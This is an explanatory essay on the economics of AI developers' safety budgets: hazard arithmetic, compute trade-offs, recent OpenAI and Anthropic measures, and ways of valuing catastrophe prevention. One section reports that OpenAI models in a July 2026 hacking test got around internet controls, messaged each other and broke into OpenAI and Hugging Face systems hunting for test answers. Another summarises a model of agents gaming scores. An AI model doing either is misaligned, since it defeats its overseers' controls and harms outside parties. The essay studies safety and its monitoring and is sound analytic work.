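# How AI developers should allocate safety spending over time when risk is uncertain and unmeasured

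## What is an AI developer deciding when it sets its safety budget?

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models, sells access to them and keeps building stronger ones. Its safety spending is the compute, staff time and money it uses to make those models less likely to cause harm. Compute, a leading developer's main input, means specialized chips and the data centers and electricity needed to run them. Setting a safety budget therefore largely means deciding which chips to use for safety this month and what other work to forgo.

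Some AI harms are ordinary, such as a model leaking a customer's data. The economic theory of safety budgets, most of it very recent, deals mainly with the extreme case, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Here, "catastrophe" means such a loss.

### Three uses for the same chips

The economist Gan (2026) gives a simple account of this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, dividing a developer's compute into three uses. Serving customers, or inference, means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and looks for better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

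Testing models for dangerous behavior, serving customers and training new models all use the same chips, so an hour a chip spends on one is unavailable for the others. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reported that customers want more of it than the company has, according to Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A developer in that position has no idle chips to give to safety research.

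A developer has to take extra safety compute either from customers, who then get less service now, or from capability research, which delays stronger models. The length of that delay depends on how research speed responds to compute. Gan uses a scenario covering the 18 months between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses top human experts. Research speed in that scenario rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the share of compute in capability research cuts the speed to about 71 percent of what it was. If the developer's total compute stayed fixed, the 18 months would become more than 25. Because total compute keeps growing, a delayed developer reaches each later stage with more chips, and the 18 months become about 22.

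Because of that growth, "the same budget" can mean either the same share of compute or the same amount. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of compute, doubling every six months, and a safety share (the fraction of compute that goes to safety research) of 5 percent. If the share stays at 5 percent, safety research gets 50 units at the start, 100 after six months, 200 after a year and 400 after eighteen months. If safety research stays at 50 units, its share falls to about 0.6 percent after eighteen months.

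Using eight times as many chips for safety may not provide eight times the protection. Gan assumes that the speed of learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount, so the 400 units at month 18 produce no more knowledge per month than the 50 units did at the start. That is defensible if experiments on larger models need proportionally more compute. If some safety work needs the same amount of compute whatever the model's size, the assumption understates how much a constant share achieves.

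### Hazard and cumulative hazard

A developer spends on safety to lower the chance of a catastrophe, and that chance changes from month to month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes it using the hazard, a concept from the economics of environmental disasters. The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened before.

The cumulative hazard over a period is the sum of its monthly hazards. Twelve months at 1 percent each give a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is a little lower, about 11 percent, because a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none has happened before. In general, a cumulative hazard of $H$ gives a probability of $1 - e^{-H}$, where $e^{-H}$ is the probability of no catastrophe.

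Cumulative hazard and the probability it implies are nearly equal when small but diverge as they grow. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, and halving it again lowers it to about 29 percent. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.12 lowers the probability from about 11 percent to about 6 percent. The same proportional cut in hazard changes the probability by very different amounts depending on where a developer starts, which is a good reason to do the arithmetic in hazard and convert to probability at the end.

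A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. In Gan's scenario, it reaches 1.20 a month at the end of full-speed development, the path a developer follows with its usual allocation and no rule. A full month at that rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. The scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole 18 months. Gan takes that number from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The number is a judgment the group offered as an illustration, and nobody has measured it.

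### Protection that stops and protection that lasts

The AI Futures Project points out that safety research can use compute either ahead of time, to study the problem, or at runtime, while the models are operating. Runtime protection includes a second model that reads what the first one does and flags anything suspicious, filters that block dangerous requests, and engineers on call to shut a system down. This protection works only as long as the developer keeps paying for it, whereas a method for training models not to deceive their users, once found, can be applied to the next model too.

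Economists have modeled safety spending both as a recurring expense and as an investment. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a society that gives up some consumption in each period to lower the hazard in that same period. The reduction doesn't carry over, so the society has to spend again in the next period. Gan instead treats safety knowledge as a stock, $S$, which research builds up. The hazard at any moment is the hazard a developer with no safety knowledge would face, multiplied by $e^{-S}$. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the stock halves every later hazard.

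Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent hazard, or chance of catastrophe, each month. Monitoring that prevents half of catastrophes cuts the hazard to 0.5 percent as soon as it starts, but the hazard returns to 1 percent when the developer switches it off. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Research at that rate takes about eight months to halve the hazard, which then stays at that level without further spending. Gan chose the 8.3 percent, rather than deriving it from an experiment, so that an extra year of research at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, figures taken from the AI Futures Project's example.

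The two kinds of protection are harder to separate in practice. Runtime protection draws on the stock of knowledge, because someone has to invent a good monitor before anyone can run it. Knowledge can also lose value, since a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Gan at first makes the optimistic assumption that knowledge keeps its full value, then drops it in a later exercise.

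### State hazard and step hazard

A developer creates risk both by running its existing models and by building new ones. State hazard is the risk from each month of operating a model at a given capability. The longer the model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the risk from each unit of capability gained, which arises because each stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows.

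According to an entry on the discussion site EA Forum, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risk and step risk in his book *Superintelligence*. The entry illustrates state risk with asteroids, since a strike becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them. Some writers prefer "transition risk" to "step risk". A footnote to *a simple model of agi deployment risk* attributes "transition risk" to the philosopher Toby Ord.

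Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose a developer has ten steps of capability ahead of it, operating a model adds 0.01 of state hazard per month, and each step adds 0.02 of step hazard. At one step a month, the developer finishes in ten months with 0.10 of state hazard and 0.20 of step hazard. The cumulative hazard is 0.30, which is a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. At one step every two months, state hazard doubles to 0.20 because the developer spends twice as long at every level. Step hazard stays at 0.20 because the developer climbs the same ten steps. The cumulative hazard rises to 0.40, a 33 percent chance.

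Going slowly would be a mistake if the extra months did not allow more safety research. The table below adds that research to the example, assuming that each month of it removes a fixed fraction of all later hazard and that each step's hazard is spread evenly over the months the step takes.

| Later hazard removed by a month of safety research | Chance of catastrophe, ten-month path | Chance of catastrophe, twenty-month path |
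|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 33% |
| 5 percent | 21% | 23% |
| 10 percent | 18% | 16% |

The slow path is still more dangerous at 5 percent a month, but it is safer at 10 percent. The models are the same in both rows, and only safety productivity differs, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers hazard. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the general trade-off in the same terms: a slower developer reaches each level of capability with more knowledge but spends more months there, so delay reduces risk only if the first effect is larger.

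A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, likewise argue that a whole society is not safe standing still if any risky technology already exists.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speed leaves total step hazard unchanged only if the danger of each new development does not depend on how many others are under way. A developer that doubles its pace finishes in half the time, so if doing so quadruples the monthly hazard from new development, its total step hazard doubles. If the monthly hazard less than doubles, the total falls.

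Their paper also describes protection that covers many dangers at once, such as monitoring wastewater for early signs of a pandemic. This protection costs less when risky work is concentrated in a short period than when it is spread over a long one. For AI, there is a fair argument for spreading the work out, since a team that supervises several untested training runs at once has less attention for each. Gan's papers assume that neither approach has an advantage, and no data yet support a different assumption.

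### Capability spillover

The accounting so far leaves out that much safety research also makes models more capable. Capability spillover is the extent to which it does. Suppose a safety team develops a training method that makes a model follow its instructions more faithfully. The model misbehaves less, but customers also find it more useful and the developer's own engineers get more done with it, so the next model arrives sooner. The earlier arrival can increase hazard because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. The developer has recorded all of this as safety spending, although part of the money in effect funded capability research.

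Some kinds of safety work add more to general AI capabilities than others. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which calls this spillover "capabilities externalities", gives anomaly detection as an example of work that can largely avoid it. Anomaly detection means spotting inputs or behavior unlike anything the system has seen before, and researchers have improved it without making models much more capable in general.

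General improvements in capability can also make a model more truthful, as *Safetywashing* (2024) observes, while raising the risk that someone uses it as a weapon. A developer could therefore report better scores on a safety test just by building a more capable model. The paper recommends that researchers publish how closely scores on each safety test correlate with general capability.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much safety research advances capability overall. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. In one projection, it assumed that using 25 percent of a company's compute for safety research would advance capability as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. On that assumption, a fifth of the safety budget is in effect spent on capability.

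### Why the right amount is hard to find

Ideally, a developer would compare the benefit of using one more chip-hour for safety with the benefit of using it for customers, and move chips until the two were equal. It cannot do this directly because it does not observe the risk. A factory can count its accidents and adjust, but the kind of catastrophe at issue here happens at most once. The AI Futures Project argues that evaluation after the fact is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

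A clean record is also weak evidence. A developer has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without catastrophe if the hazard is 1 percent a month, and a 99 percent chance if it is 0.1 percent. Someone who began the year thinking the two hazards equally likely should end it putting about 47 percent on the higher one and 53 percent on the lower. The developer therefore doesn't know how large the hazard is. It also doesn't know how much a chip-hour of safety research reduces the hazard because, as Gan acknowledges, no one has measured this.

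Developers can instead watch signals, which are observable quantities such as a capability score or a count of incidents. Signals show a change in risk only after a delay, called the measurement lag, and how much this lag matters depends on how fast the models are improving. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the capability range takes about three months at full speed, so when the developer reached the end of the range, a three-month-old signal would date from the halfway mark.

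The last difficulty is that safety has no market price. A developer can tell from its revenue what a chip-hour of inference is worth, and capability research earns its return later through better products. But customers don't pay the developer to prevent a catastrophe, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers. The developer has to use its own goals to work out what safety is worth, a figure economists call a shadow value. If it sets that value too low, it can spend far too little for years without any loss appearing in its accounts.

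## What do developers spend on safety now, and what has made them spend more?

The large AI developers publish very little about their safety spending, so the figures for 2026 come from outside estimates, scattered company statements and one stock-market filing. The broadest figure is a staff count from a Bloomberg Opinion column reprinted by Mint. The developers declined to tell the columnist how many people worked on safety, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. In March 2026 it counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

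The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people on temporary safety fellowships and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws), some of whom may not be employees. It probably also missed staff whose online profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none offered its own figure. Anthropic objected to its count of 119 in particular, saying that safety work runs through all its key teams. The objection is fair, but even if Glass.ai missed two of every three safety workers, the true share would be only about 10 percent.

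### OpenAI's increase in August 2026

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, or about 20 chip-hours for every 100 that a model uses. This monitoring is one part of OpenAI's safety compute.

The monitors add about 20 percent to the compute used by the work they monitor, not to OpenAI's total compute. This figure is also separate from the 20 percent that the company promised to safety research in 2023. If monitored work made up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitors would add about 2 percent to the company's total use. OpenAI did not say what fraction of its compute goes to monitored work.

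The money pays for a monitoring system that works in stages. Detectors that need little compute read a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators that need more. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good results. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

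OpenAI also paused some capability research. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, and was putting "significantly more" compute into monitoring. Neither post gives the number of staff moved or the share of total compute reallocated.

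Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the compute for investigating the July security incident behind these changes probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic's computing bill was about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026, so even the top estimate would cover less than eight hours of it. The bigger costs to OpenAI were probably engineering time and delayed research, which the company called significant but did not give a figure for.

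### Anthropic's measures in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a set of voluntary measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented them as first steps toward rules that legislators should apply to every leading developer.

The clearest increase in spending is in staff. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Most of these people had been building and serving models, so the company has given up some capability research and customer service in addition to spending on salaries.

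If Glass.ai's March count of 119 was right, the moves more than doubled Anthropic's safety staff, but the proportional increase is smaller if the count was far too low, as the company said. The increase is modest relative to the whole company. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the past twelve months. These figures imply at least 5,000 employees, so 100 people would be at most 2 percent of the company.

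Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data before developers shape its behavior. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

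Two other measures slow the use of finished models. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is an experiment, and Amodei regards it as a small step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

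A developer gives something up when it delays a model, but it doesn't necessarily spend more on safety. The chips that would have pretrained the next model in November are still running, and they could be doing safety research, serving customers or improving existing models. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter there raised this doubt, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving researchers to safety, which means giving up their other work whatever the chips are doing. The staff moves are therefore stronger evidence of added safety spending than the pause, although outsiders can't check them either.

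### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, published on October 26, 2026, is the most detailed public account of a leading developer's finances. The information that reporters and commentators have drawn from it relates only indirectly to safety spending.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that most of its compute goes to research and development rather than to paying customers. The research and development share is only a loose upper limit on the safety share, because it includes both capability and safety research, and the split between them can only be guessed.

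A shortage of money does not seem to limit the safety budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's funds at $131 billion. For a developer with that much money and too few chips, extra safety work mostly takes time and reduces sales, and an accountant would not record either loss as a safety expense.

It is hard to find out how much developers lose by delaying, for the same reason. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This may be the delay that Amodei announced a month later, when he described the loss as six weeks. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if "a few" means three, six weeks is half of a leader's advantage.

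A company also has reasons to describe its safety spending differently to different audiences, so its own accounts are not neutral. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was understating to investors how willing it was to make real sacrifices for safety, and read the prospectus as saying that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later Amodei was stressing those sacrifices to the public.

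### What counts as safety spending

These figures can't be added together or ranked because Glass.ai counted people, OpenAI gave a ratio between two uses of compute, and Fortune's experts estimated a one-time cost in dollars. Converting between them would require knowing how much compute each safety researcher uses, which the developers have not published.

Even when all spending is measured in the same unit, it is unclear what counts as safety. For example, a developer might use 3 of every 100 units of compute for safety research, 2 for monitoring models as they run, and 5 for training that makes models more honest, which takes place inside the ordinary training runs. The safety share is 3 percent as defined here, 5 percent if it includes monitoring, and 10 percent if it also includes the honesty training. Each number is defensible, and a company comparing itself with a rival has an incentive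 to choose the largest.

The honesty training is the hardest part to classify because it also improves capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that concrete progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general AI progress. One of his examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the early AI assistants.

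Security raises a similar problem, because stopping hackers from stealing a model's weights both keeps the model away from people who would misuse it and protects the company's most valuable property. Much of Anthropic's November effort went into this kind of security.

Headcount is becoming a less informative measure of safety effort because what a safety team can do now depends heavily on how much compute its AI agents get. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

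### What prompted the increases

OpenAI's increase followed an incident in July 2026, when its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal test of hacking skill. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the models were looking for the answers to the test.

One of OpenAI's teams saw warning signs in late May, when agents left each other messages and reached the internet without permission. This was about seven weeks before a security alert on July 19 led to a full investigation. OpenAI increased its safety spending only after the harm occurred, and it has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

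OpenAI also already had much of the protection it needed. Before July it was monitoring many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, the incident exposed a gap in monitoring coverage as much as a shortage of research.

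Soon afterwards, on August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which abilities require which safeguards. It then extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The extra monitoring can be traced to this test result alone, but OpenAI gave both events as reasons for the two-week pause.

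By its own account, Anthropic's increase had no such trigger. Amodei said that the delay followed neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred, and that the company had decided to hold itself to a higher standard. Constantin reported that as recently as August, Anthropic had seen no need to slow down. Its leaders evidently changed their minds after that, and several things could have influenced them. Safety researchers had resigned publicly, including Benton, whose *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Calls for new restrictions were also growing in Washington. The public record doesn't show whether the leaders would have made the same decision without this pressure.

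Outsiders can also influence developers through hiring. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but Amodei has a stake in the claim and no figures support it.

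### Whether any developer has a published rule

No developer appears to have published a rule that ties the size of its safety budget to a measured quantity. The closest is OpenAI's requirement to monitor models that reach a given level of capability, under which compute costs rise with the amount of work monitored. The requirement covers only runtime protection, so OpenAI could cut safety research to nothing and still meet it.

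Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on whether a new model advances the frontier, and it does not set an amount of spending. Amodei did not quantify the higher standard that the company now applies before pretraining. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty: as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors and managers decide how many chips that takes.

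## What is safety spending worth when no market prices it?

When no market prices safety spending, a developer that values it by what a catastrophe would cost the company itself will get a figure thousands of times too low.

### Why the company's own losses are a poor guide

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to AI. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a safety measure that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to Americans. A company worth $1 trillion would lose everything if humanity went extinct, so the same measure is worth $1 million to its shareholders. Counting the lives of 5,000 employees would add $50,000.

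An externality is a cost that a business imposes on people outside it. A factory that poisons a river spends too little on filters if people downstream bear most of the damage. Courts can shift such costs back to the company by making it pay damages, but it can pay only what it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this limit, which lawyers call being judgment-proof, among the reasons that AI developers may take too little care. A company worth $1 trillion faces the same maximum penalty for destroying $1 trillion of other people's property as for killing everyone, and it expects to pay less if it thinks a government will rescue it.

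A catastrophe could also wipe out the courts, customers and investors that punish companies after ordinary accidents. A well-informed shareholder is no safer after selling a reckless developer's shares and buying a supermarket's, because the catastrophe would make both worthless. A developer can therefore learn very little from share prices about the value of preventing a catastrophe.

Trout points out that safety research costs a lot up front and that rivals can use the results, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Monitoring a company's own models mostly protects that company, so a self-interested developer would probably lean toward monitoring even where research would reduce more risk.

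Self-interest justifies spending only part of the expected loss on safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result that Gordon and Loeb derived for information security. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss, because each further dollar prevents less harm. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, so the company would spend at most $3.7 billion. If it counted American lives, the expected loss would be $34 trillion and the limit would be $12.6 trillion. The percentage is the same in both cases, so the limit depends on whose losses are counted.

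### What customers do pay for

Customers pay for protection against the errors they notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Each agency can train the model further on its own data, but will also pay the supplier more for a model that makes fewer mistakes before that training. The supplier therefore gains from safety even if nobody blames it for the mistakes.

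Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for them as a group. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which helps that agency but not the industry. By Tsoy's formulas, if doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, five agencies selling fairly similar services would each do about 50 percent more safety training than would maximize their combined profit. But competition also reduces profits, in some markets enough to lower total safety spending.

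The supplier may spend too little because it has to bargain over its fee. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and the two sides split the gains evenly, the supplier counts only half the benefit of each extra piece of safety data. If the data has diminishing returns, so that four times as much does twice as much good, the supplier collects only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. All the agencies would be better off paying for more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

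Governments can change these incentives with standards, fines or subsidies. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety spending, although a very strict one may lead agencies to give up on AI or drive the supplier out of the market. Fines make accidents more expensive, which raises safety spending and reduces profits. Subsidies raise both spending and profits, but somebody has to fund them.

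Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that more data steadily reduces errors. The model is a reasonable guide to work such as training a chatbot not to give unqualified advice. Customers will pay for much of that work anyway, so a developer that counts it as protection against catastrophe overstates its effort.

Market prices might also restrain AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent cares partly about the firm's profit and partly about a score it can earn without doing useful work, such as by passing a test without solving the problem. When agents everywhere divert capacity to raising their scores, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labor, so they want fewer workers and wages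 fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it.

In the same model, diversion raises the chance of a shared disaster that destroys part of everyone's output but leaves the agents' scores untouched. This lowers the expected reward from useful work, so agents divert more, and an economy can get stuck with high diversion and high risk. Investors add to the risk because each considers its own losses in a disaster but treats the probability as fixed, although the capacity they install together raises it. A leading developer is large enough to affect the probability on its own, but it would still ignore the losses it imposes on everyone else.

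Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied that agents would divert little capacity and that shared risk would add little danger. This is weak evidence because AI models were guessing about AI models. The results on verification, meaning spending on checks that make agents less inclined to divert capacity, are more useful. If all firms add verification without changing anything else, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the gain. But a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off, which supports funding safety by expanding more slowly.

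### The value of a statistical life

Because markets price only part of the harm, economists often start from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, a figure called the value of a statistical life.

Jones uses it to derive how much a society should spend on AI risk. A typical person has income $y$, spends $x$ on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. The probability of extinction, $\delta(x)$, falls as spending rises. Consumption gives satisfaction $u(c)$, and a person who survives has a future worth $V$, which a factor $\beta$ discounts because it comes later. The person chooses $x$ to maximize

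$$u(c) + (1 - \delta(x))\,\beta V.$$

At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V.$$

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of the future. Multiplying both sides by $x$ and dividing by $c\,u'(c)$ gives

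$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \underbrace{\frac{-\delta'(x)\,x}{\delta(x)}}_{\text{effectiveness}} \times \underbrace{\delta(x)}_{\text{risk}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of life}}$$

where $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, so that $x/c = s/(1-s)$. Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption.

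Jones starts with deliberately small inputs. The risk is 1 percent and effectiveness is 0.01, so raising spending by 1 percent cuts the risk only to 0.9999 percent. The value of life is 180, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of about $56,000. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so $s$ is about 1.8 percent of a year's income, or some $550 billion for the United States. By comparison, Anthropic's total spending on computing in the first half of 2026 ran at about $18 billion a year.

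The full model gives larger numbers. In its baseline, money can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and spending an entire year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of its income on safety every year for ten years. In 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best share of income to spend averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

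The baseline result fails a simple check. In this model, spending a year's national income, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That saves 850,000 expected American lives at about $36 million each, far more than the $10 million at which Jones values them. The model counts the risk reduction from ten years of safety spending but the lost consumption from only one. The simulations have the same flaw, so their averages are too high.

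Heavy spending can still be justified under other assumptions. If the risk is 5 percent, the median AI researcher's estimate in one version of a survey that Jones cites, the same money saves American lives at about $7 million each. If the spending protects all 8 billion people alive, it saves lives at about $1.5 million each even at a 1 percent risk. The selfish argument for spending therefore depends on a fairly high risk, while the argument that counts everyone's lives holds at 1 percent, provided the assumed effectiveness is right.

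Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is. For small budgets, the best share to spend is nearly proportional to effectiveness, so a tenfold error in effectiveness produces a roughly tenfold error in the share. Spending could even have a negative effect if most of the money went to research that makes models more capable. A measurement taken today could also be misleadingly low, because the formula uses effectiveness at the best level of spending, and 1 percent of a very small budget buys very little.

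Another objection is that other ways of saving lives are cheaper. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, recommends some that save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 300 times less than the $1.5 million above. That comparison is the right one for a donor choosing between the two, and on Jones's baseline the health charities save far more lives per dollar. But those charities could not use trillions of dollars at the same cost per life. A developer also faces a different choice, because the chips it withholds from safety go to customers and capability research, not to health charities.

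The same reasoning gives a much smaller budget when a company decides for itself. A company that cares only about money replaces the value of life with its own market value, so the best share of its budget to spend on safety is effectiveness times risk times the ratio of market value to annual budget. With a market value of $1 trillion and a budget of $50 billion, that ratio is 20. Jones's smallest inputs then give 0.01 × 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 percent of the budget, which is $100 million. This share is only nine times smaller than society's 1.8 percent, but the dollar amount is about 5,500 times smaller because the company's budget is far smaller than society's income.

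### Insurance premiums

An insurer could give a developer an independent price for its risk. Suppose a policy pays $50 billion if the developer's models cause a disaster, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year. The insurer has to charge at least $50 million a year to break even. If better monitoring halved the chance and the insurer could confirm it, the premium could fall by $25 million a year, and the developer would know that the monitoring was worth at least that much to it.

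Insurance can also make a company careless because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this. They can charge each client according to its own risk, inspect its practices, leave it to pay part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and funded safety research, while others have charged too little to win business or settled for box-checking.

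An insurer can price a risk well when losses are frequent enough to count, similar enough to compare and stable enough for past losses to help predict future ones. Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI, because a developer may release a much stronger model before an annual policy expires. Trout argues that insurance could still work if governments required it only for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialized insurer would cover the few large developers. Ideally, its policyholders would own it, making it a mutual, so each developer would have a financial reason to want the others to be careful. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covers only that developer.

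Even then, the premium covers harm only up to the policy's limit, because an insurer, like a developer, can't pay for everyone's death. The premium is a usable price for disasters that society survives. If the same monitoring also prevents worse disasters, it is worth at least the saving on the premium.

### Reading a value off a chosen limit

A developer can also set a limit on its hazard first, then work out what value of safety that limit implies. Suppose its hazard is 4 percent a month without protection, and each $100 million a month spent on monitoring halves it. If the developer decides to keep the hazard at 1 percent, it must spend $200 million a month.

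The last $100 million of safety spending lowered the monthly hazard from 2 percent to 1 percent. The developer declined to spend another $100 million to lower it by a further half a percentage point. It therefore values a reduction of one percentage point at between $100 million and $200 million, so its risk limit implies a shadow value of between $10 billion and $20 billion for avoiding the catastrophe. That limit is far too loose for a company worth $1 trillion, even if it cares only about its shareholders.

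The table shows how much the same developer should spend at other values, buying another halving whenever it is worth the $100 million.

| Value of avoiding the catastrophe | Monthly spending | Chance of catastrophe left each month |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $20 billion (implied by the 1 percent limit) | $200 million | 1 in 100 |
| $1 trillion (the company's own worth) | $800 million | 1 in 6,400 |
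| $3,400 trillion (American lives) | $2 billion | 1 in 26 million |

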